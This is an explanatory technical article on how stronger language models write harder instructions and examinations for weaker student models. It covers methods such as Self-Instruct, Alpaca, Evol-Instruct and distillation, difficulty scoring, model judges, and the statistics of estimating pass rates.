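# Using a Stronger Language Model to Write Difficult Instructions and Examinations for a Weaker One

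## Instruction tuning, teachers and students

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers now routinely use the output of one such model to build or test another, often pairing a more capable model, the teacher, with a weaker one, the student. The teacher writes instructions or test questions that are meant to be difficult for the student, often with the answers. Developers can use these to find out where the student fails or to train it, and many do both. The reasons are largely practical, since a small model is cheap to run and having people write difficult questions is slow and expensive.

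Learning to predict text does not by itself produce a model that does what people ask. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) found that OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 mostly responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it should. The usual remedy is instruction tuning, which is further training on pairs of an instruction and a good response. One pair in the *Self-Instruct* data asks for the length of a word and its number of vowels, with the input "hello" and the response "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2". The training procedure presents the instruction and the input, then adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, to make this response more probable. After tens of thousands of such pairs, the model also responds sensibly to instructions that were not among them. On 119 unfamiliar tasks, this training raised GPT-3's score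 for overlap with the reference responses from 6.8 to 39.9 on a scale of 0 to 100.

### From 175 seeds to 52,000 instructions

At first people wrote most of these pairs, and the companies with the best collections kept them private. To get around this, Wang and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate new tasks. They and their labmates started the pool with 175 seed tasks, each with one worked example. In every round, their program drew eight instructions from the pool (six written by people and, once there were any, two by the model) and had GPT-3 continue them as a numbered list. Further prompts had GPT-3 supply inputs and responses for the new tasks. An instruction joined the pool only if its wording differed enough from those already in it. The pool grew to 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, at a cost of about $600.

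One author checked 200 examples and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the responses were correct. Training on the examples still helped, perhaps because many of the faulty responses were partly right or at least in the right format.

GPT-3 was its own teacher in that experiment. When Wang and colleagues had a stronger OpenAI model rewrite the responses and trained GPT-3 on those instead, the result was 10% better in human ratings. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) started from the same 175 seeds but had text-davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, write both the instructions and the responses. This gave them 52,000 pairs for under $500. The student was LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, and training it took three hours and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared student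 and teacher without knowing which was which, and preferred the student 90 times and the teacher 89.

That near tie is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison used everyday requests on topics such as email and social media, and Alpaca's developers warned that it was limited in scale and variety. They also found that Alpaca named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, a status the city lost in 1974.

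Such collections also consisted mostly of everyday requests. The instructions from *Self-Instruct* averaged 16 words and the responses 19. The prompt did not specify that new tasks should be difficult, and a model that continues a list of short, ordinary tasks tends to produce similar ones. Wang and colleagues expected the gains to be larger on kinds of task that are common in a model's original training text, and the model's behaviour to be brittle on unusual ones.

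Instructions written by people also tend to be easy. *WizardLM* (2023) had ChatGPT rate the difficulty of instructions from 1 to 10, and it rated most of those that real users had typed into ChatGPT as easy or moderate. The paper's explanation is that few annotators are experts and that writing hard instructions takes more effort than tired people can sustain. These ratings measure how hard an instruction looks to ChatGPT, which may not match how often a particular student fails it. Still, the finding motivated Evol-Instruct, the paper's set of prompts for rewriting instructions to make them harder.

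### Learning from a teacher's text

Distillation trains a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs. How much the student can learn from each example depends on what the developer can see of the teacher. At every point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, call distillation "white-box" when the developer can access these probabilities or the teacher's other internal states. The student can then learn to match the whole distribution, including the teacher's second and third choices. Companies that sell access to a model such as GPT-5 generally return only the finished text, and distillation from text alone is "black-box".

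A single token illustrates the difference between white-box and black-box distillation. Suppose the teacher gives probability 0.9 to one continuation and 0.1 to another. White-box training penalises the student for any departure from these probabilities. In black-box training, the developer sees only the token that the teacher produced, say the first, and the penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the student gave to that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 1.61 when *p* is 0.2 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. Summed over all the tokens of a response, this is the same penalty as in ordinary instruction tuning, so Alpaca was a case of black-box distillation. *SODA* (2026) still describes training on the teacher's text as the standard baseline.

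Training a small model on a stronger model's responses does not always improve it much. Chi and colleagues trained several small models on GPT-5-Chat's responses to 200,000 user prompts and used GPT-4o to score the results. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 44.0 to 47.6 on prompts of the same kind. The stronger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rose only from 50.0 to 50.6, and on a different set of instructions it fell from 49.1 to 48.2. Chi and colleagues got better results with a second network that learned to tell the teacher's responses from the student's and rewarded the student for responses that resembled the teacher's. The same Qwen model reached 52.1 with this method, slightly above the teacher's 51.7.

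A stronger teacher is not always a better one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a "small model learnability gap", in which small students sometimes learn more from the short reasoning of a modest teacher than from the long reasoning of a leading model. The choice of teacher is also limited legally, because most commercial providers forbid customers to train competing models on their output. This condition already applied to text-davinci-003 and was one reason Alpaca's creators ruled out commercial use.

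### A language model as judge

A short program can mark the vowel-counting task, which has one right answer, but it can't mark an email that turns down a job offer. Developers often prompt a strong language model to mark tasks like the email. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this practice. A model acting as a judge can pick the better of two responses or score a single response, and in either case the developer can also supply a reference answer that counts as correct. GPT-4's preferences agreed with people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

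GPT-4 was worse at grading mathematics. In 20 trials on ten questions, it accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times. It could solve at least one of these questions when asked directly, but the wrong answers it was grading misled it. When the prompt included a reference answer, the failures dropped to 3.

Model judges have improved much since then. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of obscure factual knowledge, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the same mark as human annotators on 90% to 93% of answers. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores for research ideas had a correlation of 0.59 with those of human experts, compared with 0.57 between the experts themselves. Soundness was the hardest quality for both experts and models to agree on.

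The reference answer seems to matter more than the judge's ability. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had cheap and expensive models mark answers to open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, and the cheap ones were just as reliable. On twelve of the questions Lin then removed parts of the marking scheme. Without the detailed criteria nothing measurable changed. Without the official answer, the share of the variation in scores that reflected real differences between answers fell from 0.888 to 0.628, and the marks rose. Those answers came from examination boards. When a teacher model writes a new question there is no board, and the reference answer is often the teacher's own. (Judges can have biases too, for instance towards longer answers or towards their own model family, though Lin found neither when the judge had a full marking scheme.)

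### Write, attempt, mark, select

Most methods in this field are variations on one cycle. The teacher writes a task and the student attempts it. A program, a judge or a person marks the attempt, and the mark determines whether the task is kept and what the teacher writes next.

One of the worked examples in the *Self-Instruct* prompts converts 85 °F to Celsius, giving 29.44 °C. Suppose a teacher model, given this example as a seed and asked for something harder, writes: "It was 85 °F at noon. By evening the temperature had fallen by 9 °C. What was it then, in Fahrenheit?" A fall of 9 °C is a fall of 9 × 1.8 = 16.2 °F, so the reference answer is 85 − 16.2 = 68.8 °F.

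The student attempts the question eight times because its output varies between attempts. Suppose it gives the correct answer, 68.8, twice, 36.8 five times, and something else once. A program compares the numbers and reports a pass rate of 2 in 8. The student would get 36.8 by treating the fall as a thermometer reading, converting 9 °C to 48.2 °F and subtracting that from 85. Five errors with this same cause suggest a failure mode rather than an isolated arithmetic slip.

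The developer now has a reason to keep the question and to ask the teacher for more questions about temperature differences, perhaps in a recipe or a weather report. If the student had been right all eight times, the teacher could have dropped the question or made it harder. If the student had been wrong all eight times, the question might have been too hard for it, or the reference answer might have been wrong.

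*Self-Instruct* and Alpaca used open-loop generation, which makes no use of the student's results. Each collection was complete before the student had answered anything. *Lion* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was an early example of closed-loop generation, in which the student's results guide what is written next. It had ChatGPT write new instructions modelled on the ones where the student lagged furthest behind.

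### Examining a student and training it

The temperature question could go into an examination or into a set of training data, and what makes it good differs between the two.

In an examination, a question has to discriminate, which means that models with the skill should do better on it than models without. Zheng and colleagues pointed out that MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test of knowledge, could not effectively separate chat assistants from the untuned models they were built on, although users strongly preferred the assistants. The question also needs a sound reference answer. If the teacher had made the student's mistake and recorded 36.8 as correct, the question would still separate models, but it would give lower scores to those with the skill. A sound question that a student fails eight times out of eight gives the examiner useful information about that student.

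The same eight failures may be worthless for training. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train on marked attempts, makes the student's better attempts more probable and its worse ones less so. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, there is no better attempt to reinforce. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore scores a question as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the student's pass rate. The score is zero at both extremes, 0.19 for the temperature question at 2 in 8, and highest, at 0.25, when the student succeeds half the time. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) sets a lower target pass rate and rewards a question-writing model for tasks that the student solves one, two or three times in eight.

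Tasks that the student always fails are less of a problem in distillation, because the teacher supplies the response that the student could not find. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends keeping tasks that the teacher can solve and the student cannot yet. If both fail, the student would only learn the teacher's mistakes.

A training example therefore has to be learnable as well as sound, and a single measurement of the pass rate is not enough to show that it is learnable. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) tracked 2,048 mathematics tasks while a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on them. Pass rates that were similar at the start improved by very different amounts, and some stagnated or fell. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), which deals with tasks in simulated worlds, adds that a task should be relevant to the ability the developer wants. Developers can check beforehand that a task is valid,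 but they need the learner's record over repeated attempts to judge whether it is learnable and relevant.

Training examples also become less useful as the model learns. In *PACED* (2026), the share of problems that the same small model solved between 20% and 80% of the time fell from 51% to 21% over 300 training steps, mostly because the model had mastered problems that used to fall in that range.

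Developers often want to use one set of questions for both testing and training. In automated red teaming, where one model writes prompts meant to provoke harmful or unwanted behaviour in another, they may first use the prompts as a test and then train the target model on its failures. Van Duijn and colleagues place this practice on the boundary between test data and training data. The test has to come first because, once the student has trained on the temperature question, an answer of 68.8 may show only that it has memorized the question. To check whether the student can now solve problems about temperature differences, the developer needs questions it has not seen.

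## Prompting a teacher to make instructions harder

A developer can get difficult instructions by asking a capable model for them. In Evol-Instruct, the method from *WizardLM*, the teacher rewrites an existing instruction to make it a little harder, and repeats this on the result for several rounds. This generation is open-loop because the student plays no part until its training begins. The original experiment used ChatGPT as the teacher and Alpaca's 52,000 instructions as the seeds.

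### The six rewriting prompts

Five of the prompts "deepen" an instruction. They share an opening, in which the teacher has to act as a "Prompt Rewriter" and produce a version that is "a bit harder to handle" for "famous AI systems", with ChatGPT and GPT-4 as the examples. People must still be able to understand the new version and respond to it. Each prompt then adds a request of its own:

- *Add constraints:* add one more constraint or requirement.
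- *Deepen:* if the instruction is a question about some issue, increase its depth and breadth.
- *Concretise:* replace general concepts with more specific ones.
- *Add reasoning steps:* if a few simple thoughts would solve the task, rewrite it to require several steps explicitly.
- *Complicate the input:* add data or code that the response has to deal with, such as a database table, a web page or a program.

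The first four prompts contain no examples, but the fifth includes several example rewrites. One turns "Shell scp file" (scp is a command for copying files between computers) into a user's question about copying a file from a server when only port 80 is accessible, including the failed command and its error message.

With the sixth prompt, the teacher broadens the collection by writing a new instruction in the same domain that is "even more rare" but about as long and difficult as the old one. For each instruction in each round, a program picks one of the six prompts at random, with equal probability. Over four rounds, about 48% of the instructions (5/6 to the fourth power) would get a deepening prompt every time.

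All the deepening prompts except the one for complicating the input also let each rewrite add only 10 to 20 words. WizardLM's developers wanted difficulty to rise gradually because they thought a collection full of extremely complex instructions would make the trained model generalise worse.

### Three rewrites of one instruction

An invented example shows how the steps add up. The seed is "Convert 85 °F to Celsius", and the answer is 29.4 °C.

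In the first round, the program happens to pick the prompt for adding constraints, and the teacher writes: "Convert 85 °F to Celsius, show the formula you use, and round the result to one decimal place." This version is 13 words longer and now has three things to get right, though the calculation is the same.

In the second round, the teacher makes the instruction more concrete: "A thermometer in a tomato greenhouse in Ohio reads 85 °F at noon. Convert the reading to Celsius, show the formula you use, and round the result to one decimal place." The student now has to find the relevant number in a brief scenario, which is hardly any harder.

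In the third round, the teacher adds a reasoning step by appending a sentence: "Then calculate how many degrees Celsius the greenhouse must cool to reach 24 °C." The student has to subtract 24 from 29.4, which gives 5.4. The instruction has grown from 5 words to 45 and now requires two calculations instead of one.

A rewritten instruction can differ considerably from the original. The 2024 conference version of *WizardLM* gives an example that starts with "1+1=?". The rewrites include an equation with a cubed unknown and a question about an apple and a banana, and the broadening prompt leads to questions about the speed of light and photosynthesis.

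### Discarding failed rewrites

ChatGPT also writes a response to each new instruction, and four rules then determine whether the rewrite has failed. First, a rewrite fails if ChatGPT compares it with the original and finds that the two have the same constraints, depth and breadth. Second, it fails if the response contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, which usually means that ChatGPT struggled with the task. Third, it fails if the response consists only of punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). Fourth, it fails if the new instruction has copied phrases such as "given prompt" from the rewriting prompt. After a failure, the original instruction goes back into the pool for another attempt in the next round.

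None of these rules checks whether the response is correct or whether the question makes sense. They remove a task that ChatGPT declines to do, but one that it gets wrong with confidence goes into the training data. One rewritten question in the paper's illustration, "How many times faster is light than sound in a vacuum?", has no answer because sound does not travel in a vacuum.

Later projects added stricter checks. *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets* (2025), which still calls Evol-Instruct "widely-adopted", applied it to about 1.2 million selected instructions and had a more advanced model judge the quality of the rewrites. *Code2Math* (2026) tests each rewritten mathematics problem separately for solvability and difficulty. Most of the models it tried needed several attempts to produce a problem that passed both tests. Some could easily propose ambitious changes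 but had trouble keeping the problem and its solution consistent.

### Did the instructions get harder?

WizardLM's developers ran four rounds on the 52,000 seed instructions and ended up with 250,000 instructions. This took 624,000 calls to ChatGPT, or three per instruction per round, presumably one each for rewriting, comparing and responding.

To find out whether the rewriting had worked, they had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and five people rate the difficulty of 600 sampled instructions from 1 to 10. The average ratings in *WizardLM* were:

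| Rated by | Alpaca seeds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.00 | 5.48 | 6.35 | 6.84 | 7.08 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 4.68 | 4.90 | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| People | 3.15 | 5.51 | 5.86 | 6.49 | 6.82 |

All three sets of ratings rise in every round, but 60% to 70% of the increase comes in the first. GPT-4, the stronger of the two models, gave the later rounds much lower difficulty ratings than ChatGPT did. The developers collected these ratings afterwards and did not use them to guide the rewriting.

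The effect seems less dependable for programming tasks. In *CodeEvo* (2025), five people with programming experience rated seeds, their Evol-Instruct rewrites and instructions from CodeEvo, a competing method, on a scale from 1 to 5. The Evol-Instruct rewrites scored higher than the seeds on average, but the increase was not consistent across instructions. The study had only five raters, and its purpose was to show that CodeEvo does better. Still, some of the Evol-Instruct prompts look poorly suited to code. A request for "more specific concepts" may change what a program is about without changing how hard it is to write.

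### WizardLM against ChatGPT

For training, the developers drew 70,000 examples at random from the 250,000. This matched the size of Vicuna's training set, which consisted of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The student in the first experiment was LLaMA 7B, as it had been for Alpaca.

*WizardLM* also reports how human raters compared the trained model, also called WizardLM, with ChatGPT. They preferred WizardLM's response in 28.0% of cases and ChatGPT's in 40.8%, and the rest were ties. But on the hardest instructions, those with a difficulty of 8 or more, they preferred WizardLM's response in 42.9% of cases and ChatGPT's in 35.0%.

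There are good reasons to doubt that a model with seven billion parameters outperformed its own teacher on the hardest tasks. The developers built the test themselves from 218 instructions collected from sites such as GitHub, Reddit and Discord. They do not explain how they rated the difficulty of these instructions. The only method the paper describes is asking ChatGPT for a score from 1 to 10 without any reasons. If ChatGPT rated the test as well, the "hard" part consists of instructions that ChatGPT itself rated as hard, which may have put it at a disadvantage in the comparison. When GPT-4 judged the responses instead of people, ChatGPT came out ahead on the hard instructions too. The text of the 2024 version no longer includes the comparison.

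That version has a more convincing experiment. The developers trained LLaMA 13B on 70,000 Evol-Instruct examples to produce WizardLM and, separately, on 70,000 Alpaca-style examples, also with responses written by ChatGPT. The two students therefore differed mainly in their training instructions. Over nine tests, the Alpaca student averaged 43.4 and WizardLM 59.0. Vicuna averaged 54.6 and ChatGPT 76.2. The difference between the two students was largest on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, where the Alpaca student scored 33.3 and WizardLM 75.3. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they scored 8.4 and 37.2.

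The choice of seed instructions also mattered. Training on all 250,000 examples raised the average only to 60.3, while training on 70,000 examples built from instructions that real users had typed into ChatGPT raised it to 61.9.

### Letting the model devise the rewriting method

People wrote the six prompts, which suit some kinds of task better than others. Stricter limits on running time or memory can make a programming task harder, for example, but they don't apply to a request for advice. Each new kind of task therefore needed an expert to write new prompts. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Auto Evol-Instruct, a method in which the model writes the prompts instead.

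The method starts from a single general prompt with four steps. The teacher lists as many ways as it can to make the instruction more complex, plans how to combine several of them, carries out the plan, then reviews the result and fixes anything unreasonable. The teacher may still add only 10 to 20 words.

A second model, the optimizer, then improves this prompt. The teacher rewrites a batch of ten instructions, and the optimizer reads the successive versions, notes what went wrong and revises the prompt. Because its advice varies in quality, it does this five times in parallel. Each of the five revised prompts is tested on 50 other instructions, and the one with the lowest failure rate is used in the next step. The default is ten steps, which use only about 2,000 of the instructions in total. The teacher then uses the final prompt to rewrite the whole collection.

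Zeng and colleagues count failures by looking at how the teacher responds to the rewritten instruction. A response that begins with "Thank you" and ends with a question mark suggests that the rewrite is no longer a task. For example, "Explain why the sun appears red at sunset" became a statement about the scattering of light. A response containing "please provide" suggests that the rewrite lacks information the task needs. For example, an instruction to classify a dog, a cat and an ant became an instruction to sort "the provided objects" into seven categories by seven criteria, but the rewrite left out the animals.

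The optimizer also detects subtler faults. In one seed problem from GSM8K, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. Using the starting prompt, the teacher wrote that Natalia "managed to distribute" clips to "precisely 48 individuals categorized as friends". The optimizer criticised the wordiness and revised the prompt to have the teacher identify a problem's variables, constants, operations and conditions and make those more complex. The next version was clearer, but the solution was still 48 + 24 = 72. Another early rewrite asked how many crackers a character ate while standing on one foot, blindfolded, and reciting the alphabet backward.

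The prompts still led to better students in most of the tests. Zeng and colleagues trained students of two sizes on the original seeds, on Evol-Instruct rewrites and on Auto Evol-Instruct rewrites, with the same teacher for both methods. These are the results for the smaller students:

| Test | Student | Seeds | Evol-Instruct | Auto Evol-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | Mistral-7B | 56.9 | 63.2 | 70.7 |
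| HumanEval, programming (%) | CodeLlama-13B-Python | 57.9 | 61.6 | 65.9 |
| MT-Bench, conversation (out of 10) | Mistral-7B | 6.88 | 6.80 | 7.51 |
| AlpacaEval, general instructions (%) | Mistral-7B | 84.1 | 86.7 | 84.4 |

The exception is AlpacaEval, where the prompts written by people did better. Auto Evol-Instruct was ahead on all four tests with the larger students. The search for a better prompt took about 6,000 additional calls, which is a lot for the 7,000 GSM8K seeds but very little for a collection of millions.

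Much of Auto Evol-Instruct's gain over Evol-Instruct depends on a strong teacher. The gain on GSM8K was 7.5 points when GPT-4 did the rewriting, but only 3 with GPT-3.5. *Tag-Evol* (2025) found something similar with two open models. When people had fixed the rewriting strategy in advance, a teacher with 7 billion parameters produced more useful instructions than one with 72 billion, perhaps because the smaller model's rewrites were more varied. Auto Evol-Instruct relied more on the teacher's ability, since the teacher has to invent the strategy itself.

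After about 12 optimization steps, the students' results fell quickly, possibly because the prompt had accumulated superfluous instructions. Zeng and colleagues define the best rewriting method as the one that produces the best student after training. Their search instead selects prompts with a low failure rate, which takes far less compute to measure than training a student for every candidate prompt, but a low rate only guarantees that the rewrites are usable.

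### Asking for six kinds of thinking

A teacher can also write demanding questions without any seeds to rewrite. *DS²-INSTRUCT* (Xu, Samia and Liu, 2026) starts with only a description of the task, such as answering examination questions for financial analysts. The teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, lists 50 keywords for the subject, then expands the list over 100 rounds with prerequisite concepts and more specialised topics. It also extracts keywords from passages that a search program finds in a large collection of documents.

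The teacher then combines each keyword with the six levels of thinking in Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers have used since the 1950s: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. It also writes questions about pairs of keywords, using only the middle four levels. The prompt contains the keyword, the level, a short description of the level, and a request for a "clear, unambiguous" question. The request doesn't include words like "hard" or "complex", so any difficulty has to come from the kind of thinking.

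In logic, for example, the teacher wrote a "remembering" question about the definition of satisfiability. The "applying" question gives the premises that if a system is secure then its data are protected, and that the data are not protected. The student has to conclude that the system is not secure. The highest level, "creating", is harder to test with multiple choice. The paper's question at that level starts with a request to design a logic problem, but then supplies the scenario and four options, so the student only has to pick one.

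To filter the questions, the teacher answers each one five times. A question stays if at least three answers agree, and the majority answer becomes the reference answer. This removes many ambiguous questions. But it also removes sound questions that are so hard that the teacher answers them inconsistently, and it keeps questions on which the teacher makes the same mistake every time.

Xu and colleagues trained three student models on 6,000 examples for each of seven tests in finance, medicine, science, logic and mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 48.9% to 55.0%, compared with 51.7% for a version of *Self-Instruct* with seeds from the same subjects and 53.1% for the best competing method. The other two students gained far more: Llama-3.1-8B rose from 14.3% to 42.8%, and Mistral-7B from 9.7% to 37.8%. But both had started below chance on several of the multiple-choice tests,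 probably because they failed to answer in the required form. Some of their improvement must come from learning to do so.

The result for Qwen2.5-7B is therefore more informative, and it was uneven. The model's score rose from 49.4% to 60.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only from 26.32% to 26.35% on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. In a separate comparison using Mistral-7B, leaving out the six levels worsened results on all four tests that Xu and colleagues tried, so the levels do seem to help. The study did not include Evol-Instruct, and it can't show whether specifying a kind of thinking works better than asking for difficulty directly.

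### Difficulty without a particular student

These prompts do not mention the student. The Evol-Instruct prompt calls for instructions that are harder for ChatGPT and GPT-4, although the student was LLaMA 7B. The starting prompt of Auto Evol-Instruct has almost the same wording. The prompt in *DS²-INSTRUCT* does not name a model for which the question should be difficult. The teacher has to guess what makes a task hard for AI systems in general, and the easiest way to make a task harder is to add conditions.

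The greenhouse example shows that harder instructions can miss a student's weakness. The student described earlier converted temperature differences as if they were thermometer readings, and none of the three rewrites tests this. The last one involves a difference, but both temperatures are in Celsius by then, so the student only has to subtract. If the teacher had asked for the cooling in Fahrenheit, the correct answer would have been 9.8 °F, and a student making its usual mistake would have converted 5.4 °C to 41.7 °F. That version would be no longer and much more useful for this student.

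An open-loop teacher may write such a question by chance, but the developer won't know that it matters without running the student and comparing its pass rates. *EvoMCP* (2026), which trains AI agents to use external software tools, suggests how useful that information is. Its teacher uses feedback from the student to rewrite each task for a particular learning target. The seed tasks exercised the intended target 27.8% of the time, and the rewritten ones 85.7%. This comparison is only with the seed tasks, so some of the improvement might have come from rewriting alone, without the feedback.

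## Measuring how hard an example is for a given student

A developer who wants instructions that are hard for a particular student needs a way to score their difficulty. The scores that are easiest to compute come from a model that is given only the instruction. Other scores require the student's responses or token probabilities, or results from many models. An instruction that is hard by one score may not be hard by another.

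### Asking a model for a rating

The difficulty ratings in *WizardLM* are the kind that takes the least computation, with one short model call per instruction and no formula. But the student isn't involved, so the rating model has to predict where the student would go wrong.

In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well models estimate the difficulty of questions for human students. They used about 4,200 questions from the US medical licensing examination, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, an American college admission test. The difficulty of each question was already known from human candidates' results. The researchers gave 21 models the questions with the correct answers and asked each model to estimate how difficult the questions were. They then compared each model's ranking with the human one using a rank correlation, which is 1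 when the order is the same and 0 when there is no relationship.

The average correlation was only 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44. GPT-5, which is newer and answered more of the questions correctly, reached only 0.34. Larger models were not reliably better, although size helped within some families. Qwen2.5, for example, improved from 0.24 with 7 billion parameters to 0.35 with 32 billion. The advanced models' estimates clustered towards the easy end of the scale and agreed more with one another than with the human results.

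One explanation is that a strong model cannot easily suppress its knowledge. Of the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70% were answered correctly by at least nine in ten models. Prompting a model to answer as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Averaging a model's estimates over several such roles raised the mean correlation to 0.35, but Li and colleagues attribute this to noise cancelling out, not to successful role-play.

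The estimates were also a poor guide to the models' own mistakes. On average, a model rated a question it answered wrongly as harder than one it answered correctly 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random estimates. GPT-5 had the highest figure, 67%. This is a rather indirect test of self-knowledge, because the models were rating the questions for human candidates and had been given the correct answers. A model can reasonably rate a question as hard for people and still answer it easily.

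Some of this probably carries over to students that are models, because the teacher is again much more capable than the student and has to foresee mistakes it would not make itself. The correlations don't carry over, because people and models have trouble with different things. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) compared human and model accuracy across 19 kinds of question in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google test made of questions that are easy for people, and found a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects in pictures, which people found easy, was one of the models' weakest areas.

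Another model's failures may better predict which examples a student will get wrong. In *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on published experiments about human cognition, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do badly on the same experiments. But those two models are similar in strength, and a teacher that answers nearly everything correctly has few failures from which to predict those of a much weaker student.

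The biggest difference is that a developer can run a model student on a new question, so no other model has to imitate it. Schools and examination boards want to predict difficulty because trying out a new question on hundreds of people is expensive. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) therefore trains a model to imitate candidates at different levels of ability, which may work better than the plain prompts that Li and colleagues used.

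### The gap score

For tasks that a program cannot mark, a developer can compare the student's response with the teacher's. A judge scores both responses to the same instruction, and the gap score is the difference:

gap = teacher's score − student's score

In *Lion*, the judge scores responses on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Because the judge may favour a response for its position in the prompt, Jiang and colleagues run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses, and average the scores. Suppose the teacher gets 9 and the student 7 in the first run, and both get 8 in the second. The averages are 8.5 and 7.5, so the gap is 1.0. A single run would have given a gap of either 2 or 0, depending on the order. *Lion* treats an instruction as hard if the gap is at least 1.0, so this one just qualifies. A later section covers how Jiang and colleagues chose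 this threshold.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Instruction-following Abilities of Large Language Models with Task-aware Curriculum Planning*, use nearly the same measure, which they call Model Fitting Difficulty, in a method called TAPIR. TAPIR keeps the instructions whose value is above a threshold, by default 2. It is clear from the text that the aim is to find instructions the student handles badly, so the formula should presumably be the teacher's score minus the student's. The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which, taken literally, would select instructions on which the student beats the teacher by more than two points. In the example above, the printed formula gives −1.0 and the intended one 1.0. The selection left about 11,000 of Alpaca's 52,000 instructions.

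Each gap score requires a response from both models and, with the swap, two calls to the judge. The score's main weakness is that it measures the student only relative to the teacher. If both give the same wrong answer, the gap is close to zero and the instruction looks easy. If the student is right and the teacher is wrong, a judge without a reference answer may still prefer the teacher's answer. A correct but brief response can also lose points for lack of detail, which makes the instruction look harder than it is. In both *Lion* and TAPIR, the teacher is also the judge and may favour its own responses.

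In both methods, the student has already trained on the instructions before the judge first scores it, so a large gap marks an instruction as "hard" when training on the teacher's response was not enough. The student may need more practice on some of these instructions, and others may be beyond what a small model can learn this way.

### The pass rate and its sampling error

When a program can mark the answers, the developer can estimate the student's pass rate as *c*/*k*, where *c* is the number of correct attempts out of *k*. This requires a correct reference answer but no teacher's response, and it measures the student's performance directly. But it takes a lot of computation. Eight attempts at each of Alpaca's 52,000 instructions would mean generating 416,000 responses.

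Eight attempts still give only a rough estimate. If the true pass rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*. For a question that the student solves 25% of the time, this is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 8), or about 0.15. An estimate of 10% or 40% would be unremarkable. The student will also fail all eight attempts with a probability of 0.75 to the eighth power, which is 10%. The same calculation for other pass rates gives:

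| True pass rate | Standard error, 8 attempts | Chance of failing all 8 | Standard error, 32 attempts | Chance of failing all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 | 66% | 0.04 | 19% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 43% | 0.05 | 3% |
| 25% | 0.15 | 10% | 0.08 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.4% | 0.09 | almost 0 |

Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a question's pass rate. The student answered the temperature question from the first section correctly in 2 of 8 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 65% for the true pass rate. Halving the error in such an estimate takes four times as many attempts.

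Sampling error matters most when the measured pass rate is zero. A student that fails all eight attempts might never solve the question, or it might solve it almost a third of the time and have been unlucky. The difference matters for reinforcement learning, which needs the student to succeed at least occasionally. More attempts would help distinguish the two cases, but they would not show whether the reference answer is wrong. Methods that reward a question-writing model for reaching a target pass rate have the same sampling error in every reward.

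### Retesting the failures

Many methods select questions that the student failed, often after a single attempt. Some of those failures are due to chance, so the student will do better on average when it tries the same questions again, even if it hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose a student attempts 1,000 questions once each. Its true pass rate is 95% on 800 of them and 20% on the other 200. It will fail about 40 of the easy questions and 160 of the hard ones, so the developer collects 200 failures. If the student attempts these 200 again without training, it will get about 38 of the easy ones and 32 of the hard ones right, or 70 of the 200. A developer who had trained the student between the two attempts could easily credit the training with raising its pass rate from 0% to 35%.

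The developer can correct this by running fresh attempts before training and leaving the original ones out of the count. Each question was chosen because the student failed the first attempt, so that failure gives no further information about the pass rate. In the example, fresh attempts give the correct starting point of 35%. Eight fresh attempts per question would also help separate easy questions from hard ones, because the student would solve an easy question 7.6 times on average and a hard one 1.6 times. The developer could then drop most of the 40 easy questions that were included only because the student happened to fail them once.

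The same effect can distort comparisons between models. A test built from one model's failures includes questions that the model failed by chance, so the model will look worse than it should beside models that weren't used to select the questions. Scoring the model on fresh attempts removes this distortion, but the comparison is still unfair because the questions concentrate on that model's real weaknesses.

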